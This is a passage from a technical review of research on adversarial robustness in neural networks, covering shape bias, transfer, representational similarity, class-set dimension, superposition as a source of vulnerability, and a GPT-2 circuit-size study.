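This is the best evidence that robust networks have recognisable features, though it consists mostly of pictures and the names people gave them afterwards. Visualisations of ordinary networks improve with tricks such as randomly shifting and rotating the picture during the search. Engstrom and colleagues found that, with these tricks, VGG-16 gave the best results among modern ordinary networks, but their robust ResNet-50 gave much better results without any tricks.

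An ordinary network's features may contain more of the picture than these experiments suggest. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) argues that earlier attempts to reconstruct pictures from a classifier's outputs failed because the methods were weak, and obtains high-quality reconstructions with a stronger one. Engstrom and colleagues object to such methods because a separately trained reconstruction model adds its own information about what pictures look like. Even so, when plain gradient descent fails to reconstruct a picture, the information may still be present in a form that gradient descent can't easily use.

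### Shape and texture

People mostly recognise objects by shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks rely more on texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested whether adversarial training changes this. They used 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The table shows how often each network chose the shape, as a share of the pictures for which it chose either the shape or the texture.

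| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

The change is large and similar in three very different designs, and it also appears in other tests. Chen and colleagues altered photographs that both versions of ResNet-50 had classified correctly. When they cut the photographs into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape, the ordinary network kept 58.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the figures were 4.0% and 22.3%.

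However, robustness and shape bias are not closely correlated. Under PGD with an l2 budget of 3, the adversarially trained GoogLeNet kept 31.2% accuracy and AlexNet 22.3%, yet they classified images by shape equally often.

Two networks trained with AdvProp, a method that uses both unaltered and attacked pictures, seem to be a bigger exception, though their robustness may be overstated. They kept 69.0% and 73.6% accuracy under the same attack, about twice that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but chose the shape only 31.8% and 36.9% of the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that the most robust networks in the study relied mostly on texture. However, the accuracies under attack are suspiciously close to the 77% that both networks reached on unaltered pictures. The attack took only seven steps, so it may have failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

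There is better evidence that a preference for shape can arise without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures with randomised textures chose the shape 81.4% of the time, more often than any of the adversarially trained networks. After further training on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it chose the texture 79.7% of the time.

A network that relies more on shape can still have fewer channels that respond to whole objects. Chen and colleagues labelled each channel with whichever of about 1,400 concepts best matched the parts of images where it was active. In AlexNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, but reduced the number of object detectors by 28%. The network lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors.

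Chen and colleagues switched off the channels one at a time to find out what they do. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, the "texture" channels mattered about as much for recognising shapes as for recognising textures, so a channel's label is a poor guide to how the network uses it.

Chen and colleagues also found that each channel in the adversarially trained AlexNet responded to fewer concepts, 22.4 on average instead of 26.1. They suggest that robust networks benefit from being larger because each channel computes something simpler, so the network needs more channels to perform the same task. This explanation fits the experiments on size, but they didn't test it by varying the number of channels.

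### Usefulness on new tasks

If adversarial training leads to more general features, those features should also help with tasks the network never trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a simple linear classifier to their features for each of 12 other datasets. They chose the best design and training budget for each dataset, then measured accuracy in fresh runs. These are some of the results:

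| New dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% |

The adversarially trained networks did at least slightly better on all 12 datasets, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task, which can replace the original features, the advantage mostly shrank to a point or two, and it disappeared on a few datasets.

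More robustness was not always better. The best l2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks such as telling aircraft models apart need fine detail that networks learn to ignore when trained at a large budget. They tested this by shrinking all the pictures to CIFAR-10's size and enlarging them again, which removes the detail. Accuracy on the other datasets then varied with the budget almost exactly as it did on the two CIFAR datasets.

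The features also depended on the network's size. When Salman and colleagues widened ordinary ResNet-50s, accuracy on new tasks levelled off or fell, but with adversarially trained ones it kept rising as width increased to four times the usual. Extra width seems to lead to more general features if training discourages fragile ones.

Six designs trained at the same budget of 3 had ImageNet accuracies between 41.0% and 66.1%, and those that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97). The training budget alone would not have shown which of them had the most useful features.

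A preference for shape doesn't explain the advantage either. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures did worse than adversarially trained networks on the new tasks, for every dataset compared.

### Do all robust networks learn the same features?

If robustness determined a network's features, robust networks of different designs should have similar ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, reported that they do. A common measure of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

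$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F \, \|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

where A and B hold two networks' activations on the same pictures, with one row per picture and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The score is 1 if the activations match up to rotation and scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

This measure has trouble distinguishing features that often occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most cat pictures have both, so the two networks look similar. To separate them, one can adjust a picture of a toucan until it produces the same activations in the tail network as a picture of a cat. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear network won't respond to.

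The average similarity between nine architectures was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet pictures and much lower on pictures adjusted in this way. But the more robust the networks were, the more similar they were, whatever their design. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of features.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* and found the same convergence between ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10. However, networks trained with different robust losses were only moderately similar, even when they were about equally robust. This is direct evidence that similarly robust networks can learn different features.

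*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), a later retest, also weakened the claim of universality. It used four measures of similarity between networks on ImageNet, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. On adjusted pictures, similarity rose with robustness in all three datasets. On normal pictures, it rose clearly only on the full ImageNet. As robustness increased, the networks also agreed less often about the labels of normal pictures.

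Some of that disagreement is due to lower accuracy. Two networks that are each 76% accurate must agree on at least 52% of the pictures, but two that are each 58% accurate could agree on as few as 16%. Lower accuracy can't be the main reason, though, because when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, the networks became less accurate but agreed more often than even ordinary networks did. The networks' features were similar enough to support similar answers, but the original final layers had used them differently.

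Similarity scores can also miss differences that affect the label. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures gave the features higher scores on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed.

Architecture matters more under ordinary training. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of 69 ImageNet networks by how well attacks on one fooled another. Changing the architecture affected similarity more than changing the starting weights or training settings did.

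### How many pictures count as a cat?

A different way to compare networks with people is to consider every possible picture that a network would confidently call a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions this set has. They started from random noise and raised the probability of "cat" by gradient ascent until it passed 90%. After repeating this up to a million times, they computed the participation ratio of the resulting pictures,

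$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the pictures along one independent direction. If the variances are 1, 1, 0 and 0, then d = 2. If they are 10, 1 and 1, then d is about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

For an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, d was about 10, and another method of estimating dimension gave about 20. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the set for a string of gibberish was about as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

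Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the pictures that a network calls cats nearly fill the space of possible pictures, every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them. In a simplified model, where the pictures called cats form a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D dimensions, the squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is at least about (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, this lower bound is 509 when d is 20, but only 2 when d is 3,060.

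They predicted that more robust networks would have sets with fewer dimensions. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, and ImageNet networks showed the same trend. But the sets of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. The main directions in which the pictures in these sets varied matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

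The method partly measures robustness itself, which weakens the correlation as evidence that dimension causes fragility. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change makes a network confident that noise is a cat, the altered pictures keep nearly all of those dimensions. A network that requires larger changes will give a lower figure. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly. To show that dimension causes fragility, researchers would need a training method that reduces the dimension directly and makes the network more robust as a result.

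The pictures help to test whether robust networks respond to recognisable things. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the pictures from all ten classes looked like noise. For one with 60.04%, people could recognise a dog and a horse. For one with 71.07%, they could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer, but most classes still gave unrecognisable pictures. The three recognisable pictures came from sets with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

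These results don't necessarily conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' clear visualisations, because the procedures differ. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was 90% confident, whereas Engstrom and colleagues increased an activation as far as they could, on larger images and with a different training budget. A robust network can respond strongly to insect legs and still be confident about pictures in which people see nothing.

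## When a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Adversarial examples may also depend on how a network stores its features, whatever those features are. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions, so it can keep m features completely separate by giving each one a direction at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition. They suggested that the overlaps might make networks easier to fool.

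### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer stores three features in a plane, as arrows of length 1 with 120 degrees between each pair. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their arrows, here −0.5 for every pair. To store an input, the network multiplies each arrow v by its feature's value a and adds up the results. To read feature j, it takes the dot product of the stored point with arrow j:

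$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from the other features. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly.

Now an attacker raises features 2 and 3 by 0.2 each. Each increase lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.1, so that reading falls from 1 to 0.8, although feature 1 itself hasn't changed. The other two readings are now both −0.4, which the ReLU still turns into zeros, so the output doesn't show that features 2 and 3 were raised. If the layer had three dimensions and stored the features at right angles, the readings would be 1, 0.2 and 0.2.

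With more features, these small effects add up, much as small pixel changes do in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. If n arrows spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, an attacker who changes the other features by a total l2 distance of ε can move the reading of any one feature by up to

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{n}{m} - 1}$$

This is 0.71ε for three features in two dimensions and 2ε for 100 features in 20 dimensions. The attack above had a length of 0.28, and 0.28 × 0.71 gives the change of 0.2.

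Superposition also causes errors when there is no attacker. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, each reads as only 0.5. Overlapping storage is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and they rarely occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, when five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them.

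### Crowding and fragility in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated and extended Elhage and colleagues' test of the link with adversarial examples. Their toy network squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Each column of W is the vector for one feature. A stored feature's vector has a length of about 1 and an ignored feature's has a length near 0, so summing the squared entries of W and dividing by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of stored features per dimension. A network that stores 40 of the features has 2 per dimension.

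Gorton and Lewis made the features sparser to increase superposition and then attacked the networks. Under Elhage and colleagues' attack, which finds the worst change for each output separately, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99. It also rose under a one-step gradient attack on the total error, except that it fell for a while when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They can't yet explain this drop, but vulnerability evidently depends on the geometry of the overlaps as well as the amount.

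Critics have raised two objections to this kind of result. The first is that the measure, features per dimension, depends on the scale of the weights. In an ordinary ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but doesn't change the predicted labels. This objection doesn't apply to the toy model, which uses W both to store the features and to read them, so doubling W would quadruple the output and ruin the reconstruction. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a network that stores more features also gives the attacker more features to use, so their number might matter apart from their overlap. Changing the sparsity also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with sparser features look *less* vulnerable, because fewer of their ReLUs are active and able to pass on an attack.

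They then trained the same toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition causes vulnerability and that robustness affects superposition. The second claim calls for caution because they changed the training rather than robustness itself. Adversarial training could reduce both superposition and vulnerability without either affecting the other. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so reduced superposition can't fully explain their robustness.

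### Attacks that follow the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the most carefully controlled evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. In its artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network is linear and passes its input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers knew the rule for the correct label, they could recompute the label after each attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

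They derived the most efficient attack from class j to class k:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here W_e is the matrix that maps inputs into the bottleneck, and w_j and w_k are the network's readout directions for classes j and k. The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes unrelated to j or k. PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones.

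That agreement is less impressive than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD is designed to follow, so they would agree even without superposition. The experiments that changed the amount of crowding are more informative:

- When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed at every budget.
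- When the bottleneck stayed the same size and the number of classes grew, robust accuracy fell steadily.
- When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone.

The task also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, the rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and the rate was 98%.

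Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in vision transformers with a bottleneck before the output. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between class directions. The table shows how these predictions correlated with the actual changes at different bottleneck sizes, excluding each attack's original and target classes.

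| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The tighter the bottleneck, the better the overlaps predict what an attack does to the other classes. But the correlation doesn't measure how easy the network is to fool, so the table supports the mechanism without showing how much of a real network's vulnerability the mechanism explains. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but accept that it may not be necessary.

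### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained at l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

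Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, images attacked with FGSM activated 128, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. An attack that works through interference should have this effect, but an autoencoder might also use more features to describe any unusual activations. Comparing the attacked images with equally unusual images that don't fool the network would help separate these explanations.

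### Why adversarial training might reduce superposition

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and the remaining ones overlap less. On this view, the reduced overlap is a result of robustness and needn't be its cause.

The main test used the same toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi chose 30 features at random as robust and multiplied them by 6, then multiplied the other 70, the non-robust features, by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

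The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, and nearly all of that length comes from the large features. By a rough calculation, the budget was five to eight times the size of an active non-robust feature. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any of the small features, and a network that tried to rebuild them would often be wrong. "Non-robust" also means only "small" here. The task has no labels, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by how well they predict a label before and after an attack.

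In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features had the same size and distribution, so none was less robust than the others by design. The adversarially trained network still dropped more of them than the ordinary one, and those it kept tended to point in opposite directions. It may have dropped features because crowding does more harm when an attacker can exploit the overlaps, rather than because they were fragile. Both processes could operate in real networks, and telling them apart would take a dataset in which the fragile features aren't also the weakest.

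### Does a wider network have more room?

If crowding makes networks fragile, extra width should help as long as the number of features stays the same. By the formula for evenly spread arrows, moving 100 features from 20 dimensions to 40 reduces the attacker's effect from 2ε to about 1.2ε. But if the wider network stores 200 features, the effect is 2ε again, because it depends on the ratio of features to dimensions.

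A wide layer may also leave many of its dimensions unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and increased the weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights. The last layer had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6. As that number fell, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it did with a real bottleneck.

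Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how the number of features changes with width. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, worked out each dictionary feature's share p of the total activation, and computed

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

F is the effective number of features. If four features have equal shares, F is 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

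They expected that if superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training would lower F. Instead, the effect depended on the network's size and the task's difficulty. Adversarial training as much as doubled F on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

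The same thing happened in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At normal width, adversarial training cut the number of features in the early layers by up to half and raised it in the late layers by up to four times. In a network a quarter as wide, the increase in the late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network adds defensive features when it has spare capacity and has to prune features when it doesn't.

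A network can become more robust while storing more features in the same number of neurons, which is the best evidence against a simple version of the superposition account. This doesn't rule out interference as a cause, because F counts features without measuring how much they overlap. A network might store more features in a less harmful arrangement. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

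The ResNet-18 results don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's. ImageNet has many more classes to tell apart, so a ResNet-18 trained on it may have too few dimensions for the features it needs. Also, one team measured the number of features, while the other measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

### The objection from deep, narrow networks

Some critics argue that experiments on network shape count against the superposition account. A narrow layer has fewer dimensions, so its features should be more crowded. If crowding causes fragility, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. The critics point to a 2022 paper in which Huang and others found the opposite.

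The reference could be to either of two papers by different teams, each led by a Huang. The one by Huang, Lu and colleagues fits both the date and the finding, but it only partly supports the objection. They matched networks by computation, not by parameter count or accuracy. Robustness fell quickly once the networks became deeper and narrower than the best ratio of depth to width. When they varied depth and width separately, neither correlated substantially with robustness.

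One of their comparisons supports the critics more than the general rule does. The smallest network built by their rule is about as deep as WRN-70-16, with 35 blocks to its 33, but much narrower, with 192 channels in the last stage instead of 1,024. The narrower network was more robust. However, both were trained with a TRADES penalty weight of 6, and Wu and colleagues found that wide networks need a higher weight to perform best.

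In the earlier paper, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, narrowing the last stage helped only up to a point. Reducing its widening factor from 4 to 2 went too far, while the same reduction made little difference in either of the first two stages. A lack of room for features in the last stage could explain this, but so could other effects of having fewer parameters there.

Defenders of the superposition account reply that it doesn't necessarily predict narrow networks to be more fragile. If a deep network and a wide one learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, they might have similar amounts of superposition. The critics answer that every layer has to pass on the network's information about the input, so a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron.

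That answer assumes that both layers pass on the same information. Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that they may not, since adversarial training often reduced the number of features that narrow networks stored. Neither Huang paper measured superposition, so nobody knows whether the narrow networks in these comparisons had more of it. The experiments refute the idea that extra width reliably makes a network more robust, but the superposition account implies that idea only if the number of features stays fixed.

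### Fragile patterns or crowded storage?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, whereas the superposition account attributes it to how the network stores features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one that doesn't.

Several well-known findings fit both accounts. Attacks could transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns or because they arrange their features in similar ways. Adversarial training could lower clean accuracy because the network stops using some useful patterns or because a less crowded layer holds fewer of them.

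Simple examples show that crowding and fragile patterns can each cause adversarial examples without the other. Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task has no fragile patterns, since every input is genuine evidence for its class, and crowding alone produced adversarial examples. The classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example averages 100 noisy inputs into a single number, so there is no crowding, yet a modest shift in the inputs reverses almost all its answers.

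The experiment in which networks learned from images that looked mislabelled favours the data account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the training worked because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if an attack makes a network classify an image as a deer by activating unrelated features, a new network trained on such images should learn to associate those features with deer, which wouldn't help it recognise real deer. The explanation works better if the overlapping features are related. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to overlap.

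Nakkiran's "bugs" fit superposition more naturally. These attacks fooled one network but not others that differed only in their starting weights, as one would expect if each network had its own accidental arrangement of features. But such bugs could also have other sources, and Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples by mislabelling some of the training data.

To test which account is right, researchers would need two networks that use the same features equally well but store them with different amounts of overlap. The superposition account predicts that the network with less overlap would be harder to fool, while the data account predicts no difference. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in a real network, so they tested only the effect of adversarial training in ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying activation functions that discourage overlap.

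Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" dataset made ordinary training produce more robust networks by changing only the images. It may not serve as the reverse test, though, because removing useful patterns from the images also leaves a network with less to store, which may have reduced crowding. Measuring the overlaps in a network trained on that dataset would show whether crowding fell.

### Simpler features and smaller circuits

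If adversarial training leaves a network with fewer or less tangled features, it might also make the network easier to understand. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies of the released model on the same billion tokens of ordinary text, one with attacks and one without. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, not the tokens themselves.

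Both copies still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. On this task, the robust copy used 1,196 of its sparse autoencoder's features, 26% fewer than the ordinary copy's 1,612. The autoencoder also rebuilt the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error.

A circuit is the part of the network that does a particular job. Elimadi treated the model as 32,491 connections between its components, kept the most important ones and fed the rest values from a sentence with the names swapped. Faithfulness measures how much of the difference between the full model's scores on the two sentences the circuit restores. If the full model scores 4 on the original sentence and −4 on the swapped one, a circuit that scores 3.2 has a faithfulness of 90%. The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each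 level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Fewer features therefore meant a smaller circuit only when the circuit had to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust copies that passed the study's checks, and in a pair trained on different text. The ties at 80% and 85% may hide small differences, because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes.

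The study also affects how to interpret the ResNet-18 results. As the copies became more robust, the variation in their activations tended to concentrate in fewer directions. That would make the activations easier for an autoencoder to rebuild even if the features overlapped as much as before.

Elimadi varied the strength of adversarial training but not the size of the model, and the comparison was fair only on the sentence-completion task. On a second task, giving a year later than a given one, the robust copy scored 0.442 and the ordinary copy 0.671, so the robust copy's smaller circuit there may only reflect its weaker ability.
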